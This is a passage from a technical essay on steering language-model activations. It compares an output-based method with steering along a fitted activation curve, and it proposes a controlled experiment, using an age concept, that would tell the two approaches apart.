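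Where G is exactly zero, it doesn't determine the step. Wang and colleagues note that a family of steps then has the same second-order cost, and they choose the shortest in Euclidean length. So the output-based method also relies on a Euclidean choice, which activation data could replace. One could damp with a multiple of the inverse covariance of natural activations instead of the identity matrix. That would penalise moves in directions where activations vary little, and it would transform correctly under a change of coordinates. None of the methods described here uses this damping.

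### A test that would separate them

Both groups reject the straight line because unrelated words gain probability along the way. The published numbers can't show which approach is better, because the two groups measure nearly opposite things. Wang and colleagues compare only the words outside the concept, while Wurgaft and colleagues merge all of those words into one. An edit could therefore do well on either measure and badly on the other.

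In a fair comparison, each method would steer the same model at the same layer, insert activations in the same way, and stop at the same probability of the target answer. The comparison would then measure the off-target divergence over the whole vocabulary and how far the steered activations are from natural ones.

Age would be a good concept for comparing the two geometries, because they should give different results halfway from 36 to 91. A path of least change in the output should give a mixture of ages near 36 and ages near 91, while a path along the activation curve should give ages in the sixties. Finding the mixture would confirm that the methods differ, but it would not show that either is better.

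A test would need to let the model keep writing after the edit. If its later text deteriorated more after output-based steering than after steering along the fitted curve, even though output-based steering had changed the next token less, keeping activations typical would be worthwhile in itself. If the later text was equally good with both methods, the fitted curve would have no benefit for someone who only wants to change the answer.
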